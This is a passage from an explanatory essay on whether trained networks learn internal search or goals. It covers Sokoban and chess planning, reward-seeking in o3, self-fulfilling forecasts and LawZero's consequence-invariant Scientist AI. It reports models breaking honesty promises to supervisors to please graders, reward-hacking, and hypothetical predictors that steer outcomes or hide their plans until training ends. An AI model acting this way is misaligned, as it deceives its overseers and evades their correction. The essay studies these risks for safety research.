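*From Prompts to Posteriors* also compares models with an ideal Bayesian program in two guessing games. In one, the player identifies an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The researchers kept a changing list of possible animals, and the model rated each one only by how well it fitted the answers so far. These ratings were then converted into probabilities. In the other game, the player uses up to six experiments to identify one of eight invented types of protein, and the prompt gives all the relevant probabilities.

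Without written reasoning, every model did badly. By the end of both games, the models gave the correct answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal program did. With written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it matched the program on the simpler version of the protein game. In the animal game, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The most capable model tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro, dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

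These failures count against the idea that language models compute accurate posteriors in a single pass. They are not evidence of hidden goals, because a model using imperfect rules of thumb would fail in the same ways. With written reasoning, the remaining errors in the simpler protein game were mostly arithmetic mistakes. A model that was steering its users should make errors that favour some outcome. The games were not designed to detect such a bias, because the model's choice of animal or protein affected nothing outside them.

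## What networks trained to choose actions have been found to compute

When training rewards a network for the effects of its outputs, comparing possible plans can directly raise its score. The best evidence that training can produce an internal search comes from networks trained this way. The most detailed example is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a type of network that plays the game well. It is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next, and it runs the same three layers three times for every move. It has no simulator and no built-in search routine. It learns only from rewards: 1 point for pushing a box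 onto a target, 10 for finishing the level, −1 for pushing a box off a target and −0.1 for every step.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how one of these networks plans. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. A high number in a "right" grid means a box or the player will move right from that square. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the plan appears as two high numbers in a "down" grid and two in a "right" grid. Some grids hold moves coming up soon and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

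The network builds these paths through four processes:

1. It marks possible first moves beside the boxes and the player, and possible last moves beside the targets.
2. It extends each path a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It tends to go straight on and turns when something is in the way.
3. It puts negative numbers where a path hits an obstacle. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative numbers back along the path and erase it, which lets another route take over.
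4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger one is left.

As an example of the last process, suppose a box can go right first or down first, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. In each round, each strength falls by half of the other. After one round the strengths are 0.35 and 0.20, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025. In the third round the weaker one falls to zero, so a small lead settles the choice.

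Taufeeque and colleagues changed these numbers to confirm that the network uses them. In 86% of cases, they could make the player take a different action of their choice by editing the grids for box movements. When they erased what the 59 path grids had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 path grids picked at random reduced it by 41.3%. They also cut the connections through which "down" and "right" weaken each other, and both routes stayed active.

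The researchers also used their findings to extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. Four other networks, trained separately, had similar mechanisms.

More thinking time helps too. When researchers showed the network the starting position ten times before its first move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. The network also gives itself extra time by often pacing in circles before pushing a box. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the plan changes faster while the network paces. Five steps of pacing lose 0.5 points and finishing a level earns 10, so the pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about five percentage points. The network need not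 calculate this each time, because training could have given it a fixed habit of pacing when its plan is incomplete.

Taufeeque and colleagues, including Adam Gleave and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organization FAR.AI, conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, they call the network they studied a "model organism" of a mesa-optimizer, meaning a simple example that researchers can study to learn about more complicated cases. The network has 1.28 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smallest GPT-2.

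The network meets most of the requirements in Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Its candidates are paths, each with a strength, and it takes the stronger path. Because a path gains strength by leading to a target, this is also goal-directed search, unlike regression inside a transformer. The least certain requirement is a stored objective. The reward penalizes every step, but the strengths don't record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from timing, not from a stored score. The slides describe the strengths as "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

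The network's learned objective also differs from the reward it was trained on, though the difference is harmless in this case. The plans the researchers found are all for the current level. The input shows that level's targets, much as a query gives a route planner its destination.

### Chess and foraging

Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network that plays chess well without explicit search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) cite that work in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* when they say that networks arguably approach grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues' result fits the earlier claim that a large enough network could play well using only rules of thumb, but their network might still have done some searching internally.

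Jenner and colleagues looked inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, to see whether it considers future moves. The network receives a position and gives a probability for each legal move, without help from Leela's tree search. They found that in certain positions the network looks ahead rather than relying only on recognizing patterns, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once. They do not show that it looks ahead in all positions.

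*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as having 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, with a separate representation for each of the 64 squares. This separation lets researchers run the network on two slightly different positions and copy the activity for one square from one run into the other. If altering the activity for a square that matters only two moves later changes the network's current choice, the network is using information about future moves.

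A network that finds a move by looking ahead may still not play it. Suppose a player can give up a queen to force checkmate two moves later. Most moves that lose a queen are bad, so a network may have learned a strong bias against them. That bias could keep it from playing the move even if its inner layers represent the checkmate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned biases of this kind do override look-ahead in Leela's network. A network's failure to play the best move is therefore weak evidence that it did not search for it.

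Leela is a less clear example of learning from reward than the Sokoban network. It plays games against itself, using a tree search to choose every move, and its policy network learns to predict those choices. So a network can learn to look ahead by predicting the moves of a search, without a reward for winning. This fits the earlier point that predicting people may require some of the computation they use to pursue goals.

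In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on a less structured task, surviving in randomly generated arenas where they had to explore and remember where food was. The networks developed organized exploration and what the researchers call implicit planning. The researchers could recover these patterns only with analysis methods inspired by neuroscience. Because the evidence comes from behaviour, it is weaker evidence about the algorithm than the Sokoban network's weights are.

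### Seeking reward

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on many tasks, often with an automatic grader scoring the model's work. A model could do better on almost all of these tasks by working out what the grader will reward and then doing it.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this strategy, reward-seeking, from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known example of reward-hacking, a game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect points. It was not seeking reward, because it had no concept of a grader. A model might also seek reward without reward-hacking, for example if it notices that it could cheat on a test of its code but solves the problem properly because it expects the grader to catch cheating.

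Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. The researchers used training to change the model's beliefs because a statement in the prompt might have looked like a test.

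They then put both copies in a situation where the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
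|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the rates, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend across 14 coding tests, using documents that described harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The effect of the documents changed little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the late version was not just more easily influenced by documents of any kind. Training a different model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage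 points.

These answers depend on what the grader would do with them as well as on the query. The measurements can't show whether a high score is the model's final goal or a means to another one. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation, so a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

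### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues compared stages of training but did not test whether a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. They expect reward-seeking to spread with more training, because following the grader's preferences works in many settings.

In a simple model of selection, the spread of a behaviour depends on how common it is at the start and how much the reward favours it. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in about one answer in 1,000, and the reward favours this enough to double its odds every 100 training steps. After 1,000 steps the odds have doubled ten times, and about half the answers include such reasoning. Without that advantage, the share would stay at about one in 1,000. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same two quantities to predict what reinforcement learning will do to a language model. Across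 318 training runs, its predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

Training on more types of task favors general strategies, because they get practice on every task. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training updates. A trick that works on only one type of task takes 500 updates to learn, and learning to work out what graders want takes 2,000. With ten types of task, each trick gets 1,000 updates, so the model can learn them all. With 100 types, each trick gets only 100 updates, which is too few, while the general strategy still gets practice from all 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model divides up training in much the same way, except that its general strategy is search.

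Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It gives researchers a shared way to test the arguments about how training changes a model that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of selection, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and gives conditions under which this would happen. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and both kinds can improve with practice. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking became more likely with more environments if it gave better results on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as direct skills did. The rarer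 reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to take over, following roughly a power law.

The essay warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic". In practice, an AI trying to please a grader with good code still has to know how to write it. One reader objected that reward-seeking may not be worth learning as an extra step if it depends on the direct skill anyway. The essay proposes testing the assumptions on language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, how much reward-seeking helps.

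The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking. General-purpose inference carries over in the same way. The variety of tasks alone does not determine which general strategy a network learns. If the score is log loss on a fixed set of facts, the best strategy is to estimate the posterior accurately, and modeling the grader can't improve on it.

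Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. According to the paper, it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because some training methods may let the intended motivations score almost as well.

### A comparison that changes only the score

Taken together, these results suggest that varied training favours whatever general strategy the score rewards. In the regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues found that variety pushed transformers towards a general method of inference. Højmark and colleagues found that a model trained on tasks with graders came to follow its grader. However, the studies differ in almost everything else too:

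| Network | Task | What training scores | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues' transformers | Regression from a few examples | Accuracy of a predicted number | Answers close to a posterior mean |
| Sokoban network | Pushing boxes onto targets | Progress, with a penalty for each step | Paths that the network extends, erases and selects |
| Leela's policy network | Choosing a chess move | Agreement with a tree search | Look-ahead in some positions |
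| OpenAI's o3, without safety training | Coding and other tasks | The grader's verdict | A growing tendency to side with the grader |

The Sokoban network might plan because of its rewards, because the puzzle requires planning, or because its layers match the layout of the board and run several times per move. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained to find paths also built routes by joining shorter pieces, although nobody rewarded them for reaching a destination. This suggests that the task itself strongly influences what a network learns to compute.

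A controlled experiment could change only the score, keeping the network and the data the same. Suppose a simulator generates thousands of types of machine, each with its own rates of wear and faults. For each problem, the network receives a description of the machine, a record of good and faulty parts, and a description of the inspector who will read its report. It reports a probability that the machine is worn, and the inspector stops the machine if that probability reaches a threshold. Stopping the machine costs 2 units, and leaving a worn machine running costs 10. Each problem ends with the report, so the network's answers can't change the evidence it sees later.

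Three networks would start with identical parameters and receive the same problems in the same order. The first would train on log loss in the usual way. The second would receive its log score as a reward, so it would have to learn by trying different reports. The third would also learn this way, but its reward would be higher when the factory's costs were lower. Any difference between the first two would come from using reinforcement learning, and any difference between the second and third from what the reward measures.

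If the evidence gives a 30% chance that the machine is worn, leaving it running costs 3 units on average. Stopping it costs only 2, so the third network does best by reporting whatever will make the inspector stop the machine:

| What the score measures | Best report if the threshold is 50% | Best report if the threshold is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, trained in the usual way | 30% | 30% |
| Log score, given as a reward | 30% | 30% |
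| The factory's costs | 50% or more | 90% or more |

The researchers would then repeat the experiment with more types of machine and inspector but the same total number of problems. If variety makes networks more likely to consider outcomes regardless of what the score rewards, the first two networks' reports should start to depend on the inspector. If variety favours only the general strategies that the score rewards, those two networks should get better at inference on new machines while still ignoring the inspector. The third should learn to adjust its reports for new inspectors.

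The third network would not need to search for this, because it could follow a short rule, reporting at least the threshold when the chance of wear is above 20% and less than the threshold otherwise. To make search useful, the researchers could give the inspectors irregular rules, so that the network could find a good report only by working out how the inspector would react to several candidates. They could then look for those candidates inside the network and alter them, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with paths. If only the third network compared reports by their effects, the score would be the cause of the difference, because all three cases would use the same network and data.

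A small network like this has no general concept of a grader, so the results might not apply to a language model that has one. Researchers could run the same comparison on copies of one language model, but the text it learned from would already describe graders, rewards and people who tell inspectors what they want to hear.

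## What would give an inference procedure aims beyond its query

In the proposed experiment with the inspectors, the network trained on the factory's costs should learn to adjust its report to whoever will read it. Its answers would then depend on the effects of giving them, as well as on the evidence and the question. Searching through explanations or calculations does not create this dependence, however thorough the search is, so it has to come from something else.

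### A test for reach

We can apply the definition by changing what the answer would cause, keeping the evidence and the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes. For example, moving the inspector's threshold changes what the answer would cause but has no bearing on whether the machine is worn. It changes the answer from the network trained on the factory's costs, but not from a program that only computes posteriors.

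*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents in nearly the same way, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. Heading right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start heading left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe gets wider.

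A variation on the experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means to the cheese. An experimenter could test the medical program the same way, by telling it that returning patients no longer bring the clinic money. If its reports then stop depending on whether the patient will return, the visits were only a means to the money.

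The result also depends on what counts as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore call the thermostat an agent only together with the process that created it. They take the same view of most networks trained by reinforcement learning, because the parameters stop changing when training ends.

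A predictor therefore needs two tests. In the run-time test, the experimenter tells the trained network that its answers will have different effects. In the retraining test, a new copy learns in a world where its answers do have different effects. Suppose a network always overstates wear by 20 percentage points because its training rewarded low factory costs and worn machines were expensive. It might pass the run-time test by ignoring everything in the query about the inspector. The retraining test would show that the network would have learned to understate wear if stopping a machine had been the expensive mistake.

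### Five premises that could supply reach

The most direct premise is that the program chooses its answers for their effects. It considers several possible answers, predicts what each would cause, and gives the one with the best result. This alone would give the program aims beyond its query. The best result could be money or power, but it could also be the lowest total log loss over all future queries, which the program pursues by nudging users towards easier questions.

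Rewarding the effects of answers during training is also usually enough to give an inference procedure aims beyond its query, provided that different answers lead to different rewards and that training works well. The finished network may compare effects at run time, or it may only have a habit that used to have good effects. Developers can create this kind of reward by accident. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio warns against optimizing for prediction errors after deployment, because a system could reduce those errors by influencing engineers to give it more computing power. Selection has the same effect as reward. A developer who trains ten predictors on fixed data, deploys them all and keeps the one that had the best effects has applied about 3.3 bits of selection for effects.

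Memory that persists across queries can help a program pursue aims beyond its current query, because it lets the program spread a plan over many answers, such as by gaining a user's trust now and exploiting it later. But memory alone doesn't give a program such aims, since a weather forecaster can remember yesterday's readings without having any plans. Memory isn't required either, because a network can have such aims without it.

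Knowledge of its own situation can also help a program pursue aims beyond its query, but doesn't give it those aims. A program can't deliberately influence a bank's depositors unless it represents the fact that they will read its forecast. An honest forecaster needs the same knowledge, because the forecast may affect what the depositors do.

The last premise is that a network reuses machinery it built for modelling people. Suppose the query is to predict a fraudster's next message to a victim. A good prediction may require working out which message is most likely to get the money, so the network may contain a routine that takes a person's goals and beliefs and returns a plan. For the network to reuse this routine for its own ends, as Hubinger and colleagues feared, the routine would need a goal that did not come from the person in the query, and its plan would have to determine the network's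 answer instead of serving as a forecast of that person's behaviour. Log loss on this query rewards neither change.

One reader of their paper described a different route, in which the whole network might best predict a human-like reasoner by becoming one, including its motives. This is more plausible for a network that mostly continues human writing, since its task is to write what the writer would have written. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a network that learns directly from their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. One permanent set of motives is less useful for a network that answers questions about fraudsters, bridges and the weather.

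| Premise | Is it enough for reach? | Can it hold in an honest predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| The program chooses answers for their effects | Yes | No |
| Training rewards the effects of answers | Usually, if different answers earn different rewards | Only if honest answers happen to earn the most |
| Memory persists across queries | No, but it allows longer plans | Yes |
| The program models its own situation | No, but deliberate influence requires it | Yes, and some forecasts require it |
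| The program contains machinery for modelling people | No, but it supplies a ready-made planner | Yes, and predicting people may require it |

### A forecast that makes itself true

Forecasts of inflation, crime and deaths can all change the thing they forecast, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. This makes it harder to tell an honest predictor from one with aims. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

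f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

An announcement of 70% leads to an actual chance of 71.8%, and an announcement of 50% leads to 47.6%. Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% come out exactly right, but 60% is unstable. Suppose the newspaper repeats its forecast every week, each time announcing the chance that the last forecast produced. The forecasts will approach 90% if the first is above 60%, and 10% if it is below. The bank therefore has two stable self-fulfilling forecasts, one much worse for depositors than the other.

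A predictor can know that a forecast affects the outcome without using that influence. If it is asked for the chance of a bank run supposing that the newspaper prints 90%, the correct answer is 90%, and supposing that the newspaper prints 10%, the correct answer is 10%. Giving these answers describes the forecast's influence but doesn't involve choosing which forecast the newspaper will print. A program uses its influence to choose if it compares the two outcomes and prints the number that leads to the one it scores higher.

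A careless version of the run-time test would confuse the two. Suppose the experimenter says that all deposits are now insured, so depositors no longer react to the news. The honest answer to the question about printing 90% might then fall from 90% to 15%. The answer changes along with the forecast's effects, but only because the depositors' reaction is one of the facts the question is about. For a fair test, the query should include as evidence what the newspaper will print and how depositors will respond, and the experimenter should vary only effects that do not bear on the correct answer.

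When more than one forecast would be correct, the experimenter can also let the program choose which to print. Suppose it normally prints 10% but switches to 90% when told that the newspaper's owner would profit from the bank's collapse. Either forecast would be accurate once printed, but the switch shows that the program has an aim beyond answering its query.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* counts a system as caring about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. This definition needs the same correction, because taken literally it would include an honest forecaster that accounts for the depositors' reaction. The article's main example, a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game, is a clearer case of using influence.

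Wanting only a good score for accuracy does not prevent the problem. Suppose a program has no stake in the bank, but works out the expected log loss of every possible announcement and prints the one with the lowest:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
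| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

The program scores best by announcing about 97%, even though this overstates the chance of a run by about three points. Raising the announcement from 90% to 97% makes a run more likely and so easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the overstatement lowers it. If the same program had to write in a sealed envelope what would happen if the newspaper printed 97%, it would score best by writing 94%. Comparing sealed and published forecasts is therefore another way to detect reach.

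The bank example generalizes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is dishonest, even though exactly one honest forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* explains that a trained model could end up making such forecasts if it contained a search that chose between predictions by their expected score. Internal search matters here because the candidates are announcements, and their scores depend on what the announcements cause.

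A program that considers only honest forecasts still needs a way to choose between 10% and 90%. One proposal is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes a situation that won't occur, because somebody will read it. If the chance of a run is 20% without a forecast, printing 20% lowers it to about 16%.

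Heitzig also argues that any rule for picking one self-fulfilling answer gives the system a means of influence that it could learn to use. Heitzig instead proposes reporting a range, the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct whichever part of it readers act on. Under a mild assumption about how readers respond, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would reach from there. For this bank, the range is 10% to 20%, which excludes 90% even though that value is also self-fulfilling. A variant includes every self-fulfilling value, but here it would run from 10% to at least 90%, which is too wide to be much use to a depositor.

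Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to code outside the Predictor. People can inspect this code, and it may select the safer forecast, here 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the most uncertain one, the newspaper would print 60%. Both rules take the decision away from the network, but a run is six times as likely under the second, so a rule that ignores consequences still affects how likely a run is.

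### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's main protection against aims beyond the query is consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues require that the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network not depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of its outputs. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out keeping whichever version made the fewest errors after deployment, since a network can reduce its errors by making the world more predictable. Fornasiere and colleagues add that training must not optimize for anticipated future performance, because a network could learn to steer an imagined world just as it could a real one.

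The Predictor can still learn what its answers would cause. A training query can be about how likely a bank run is if the system announces 90%. The loss depends on how far the Predictor's answer is from the posterior, with no reward or penalty for a bank run itself. If a bank run later happens, the record of it can be added to the dataset for later training as another observation to explain.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, by relabelling possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities. For example, a relabelling could swap heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled twin the same way. A reward for futures with more heads would fail this condition, because it would favour one twin over the other.

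The main illustration is a counter that moves one step left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right equals whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in this range is self-fulfilling. To steer the counter to position 5, a Predictor would announce 75% at every position below 5 and 25% at every position above it. But swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must make mirror-image announcements at mirror-image positions. If it announces a 75% chance of moving right at position 3, it must announce 25% at position −3, where the counter then becomes more likely to move away from 5, so it can't steer the counter to 5 from every position.

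Such a Predictor could still steer the counter to 0, because the mirror leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether queries can express them. They impose the condition on training, not on each Predictor, because a half-trained network makes asymmetric errors and would almost certainly fail it.

Under the retraining test, consequence-invariant training on a fixed dataset produces the same Predictor whatever its answers would cause. Training therefore does not give the Predictor aims in the way a designer gives a thermostat its purpose. This does not rule out a network acquiring aims beyond its query for some other reason.

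An online post titled *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a predictor could develop aims beyond its query even when all the training data are fixed. The post uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that considers a wide range of actions and takes whichever best serves its objective. A general predictor already makes thousands of small decisions every second, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking, and training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. If the predictor then becomes able to influence people or obtain more computing power, it would be natural for it to use these abilities for accuracy too. The post acknowledges that generality does not make this inevitable.

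A commenter replied that training would work against such behaviour. Suppose the correct posterior is 30% and the network reports 50% to make later questions easier. Its expected log loss rises by about 0.08 nats. With fixed data, the report can't change the later questions, so nothing offsets the loss, and gradient descent weakens whatever produced the report. The post's author answered that a capable enough network would report honestly until training was over. The commenter pointed out that a network could also wait until after training and then crash or display a picture of a paperclip, and that fitting the training data is no reason to expect any of these networks in particular. Gradient descent would also have to pass through clumsier versions that sometimes mistook training for deployment, and it would correct them. The commenter granted that this correction might teach concealment,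 but thought it would be simpler for the network to stop planning.

The commenter's argument is persuasive against the possibility that a network gradually learns to steer through practice. It is weaker against the possibility that a network first develops a planner to predict people and only later connects it to a goal, because training for accuracy would reinforce the planner at every stage.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

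Bengio and colleagues try to show that such accidents are rare. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, with outer code blocking the answers it rates as risky, would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answers at all. They prove that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

All possible Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. In each band, some fraction of randomly initialized networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which provides no protection.

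Training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each band by at most C_bad, so the average over all the bands can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that both numbers are small, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no direct signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if danger happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as gradient size.

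The argument for a small R_shell is that serious, lasting harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to harm them all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. In the talk, Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200.

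These figures greatly understate the risk if a single rule can produce all the errors, just as a short Go program can produce many winning moves. Bengio and colleagues say that the independence in their example is only illustrative and that the theorem does not need it. But without independence, the size of R_shell depends on how common such rules are. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, 10^−20,000 corresponds to about 66,000 extra bits, or 8 kilobytes. A harmful rule that adds only one kilobyte to an honest Predictor would be vastly more common than the example suggests.

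This again raises the compression argument's central question of how many more bits a goal-directed version takes. Random networks almost never predict accurately, so in the low-loss bands, R_shell measures what fraction of the rare accurate ones are dangerous. The earlier comparison of program lengths gave very different results under different assumptions. Random initialization may not weight programs by their length, but the claim that R_shell is small still needs better support than counting errors.

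In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible queries grows. They acknowledge a related weakness, since this advantage could disappear if harmful errors lie mostly in directions that hardly affect the training loss. They suggest testing the claim by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. This test could refute it by finding many, but could not prove the claim true.

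The bound also has limits unrelated to hidden goals. It covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, and it measures danger by the ideal posterior, so it does not count hazards that the posterior misses. An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, raises a similar problem with an earlier bound from Bengio and collaborators, which holds only if the system considers the true theory of the world and gives it a positive prior. The critique argues that checking this for an open-ended system would require the same knowledge that the guarantee was supposed to replace.

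### An optimizer hidden in the weights

Bengio and colleagues' main reply to the worry about inner optimizers is that the bound does not depend on why a Predictor makes its errors. Errors from an optimizer or from poor approximation would have to form the same rare pattern to cause lasting harm. Training must also give substantial weight to questions about harm, so an optimizer that kept describing dangerous actions as safe would increase its loss. When the system answers through the Explainer's statements, any planning the network can put into words should appear there for people to inspect.

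They concede that some of what a network represents may never appear in words. Getting a model to reveal such information, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is only partly solved. An optimizer could therefore still go undetected in the weights, though they expect it either to show up in its explanations or to make the coordinated errors that their bound treats as rare.

The loss might penalize the optimizer only weakly if it steered on just a few chosen queries. If it steered on one query in a million and added 5 nats to the loss each time, the average loss would rise by 0.000005 nats, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Giving extra weight to questions about harm would increase the penalty, but only for steering on the kinds of question in the training set. The case against such an optimizer therefore depends mostly on whether networks like it are rare to begin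 with.

### Beliefs about itself and goals from outside

Another criticism of the Scientist AI does not involve an optimizer. One reader of the original proposal argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world did not match reality.

This might happen in the bank example. Suppose a predictor assumes, without good reason, that it always announces the gloomier of two possible forecasts. It therefore expects depositors to see a 90% forecast, predicts a 90% chance of a run, and turns out to be right, so no later observation corrects the assumption. Telling the predictor who would profit from a run would not change its answer, so it has no reach. But its influence on banks would be as consistent as if it had a goal.

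The Scientist AI avoids this trap if every question about a published forecast states the number that the system will publish. The Predictor then does not need to predict its own output. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem, since most of them concern forecasts that nobody publishes.

Goals can also come from code around the Predictor. Suppose a company writes a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions, asks the Predictor how each would affect sales, and carries out the one with the highest forecast. This program automates the last step of planning as inference. The Predictor passes the run-time test on every query because each answer depends only on the evidence and the question. The complete system fails the test because the program would choose differently if the actions had different effects.

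One critic concluded from cases like this that the distinction between predictors and agents is mostly one of labeling, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender replied that an agent's outputs have to depend on how people will respond to them, whereas an oracle's answers follow a standard of truth that does not depend on the response. The defender made an exception for self-fulfilling forecasts, where truth alone does not settle the answer. Apart from those, the reply is right about the component that makes the predictions, but it gives no assurance about what people will build with that component.

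Bengio and colleagues want any such goals to sit in outer code that people can audit. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* replies that keeping other goals out is a matter of governance, because no theorem about the training objective can show that "no one will add a scaffold" (outer code of this kind). A company with a copy of the Predictor could add its own scaffold in an afternoon.
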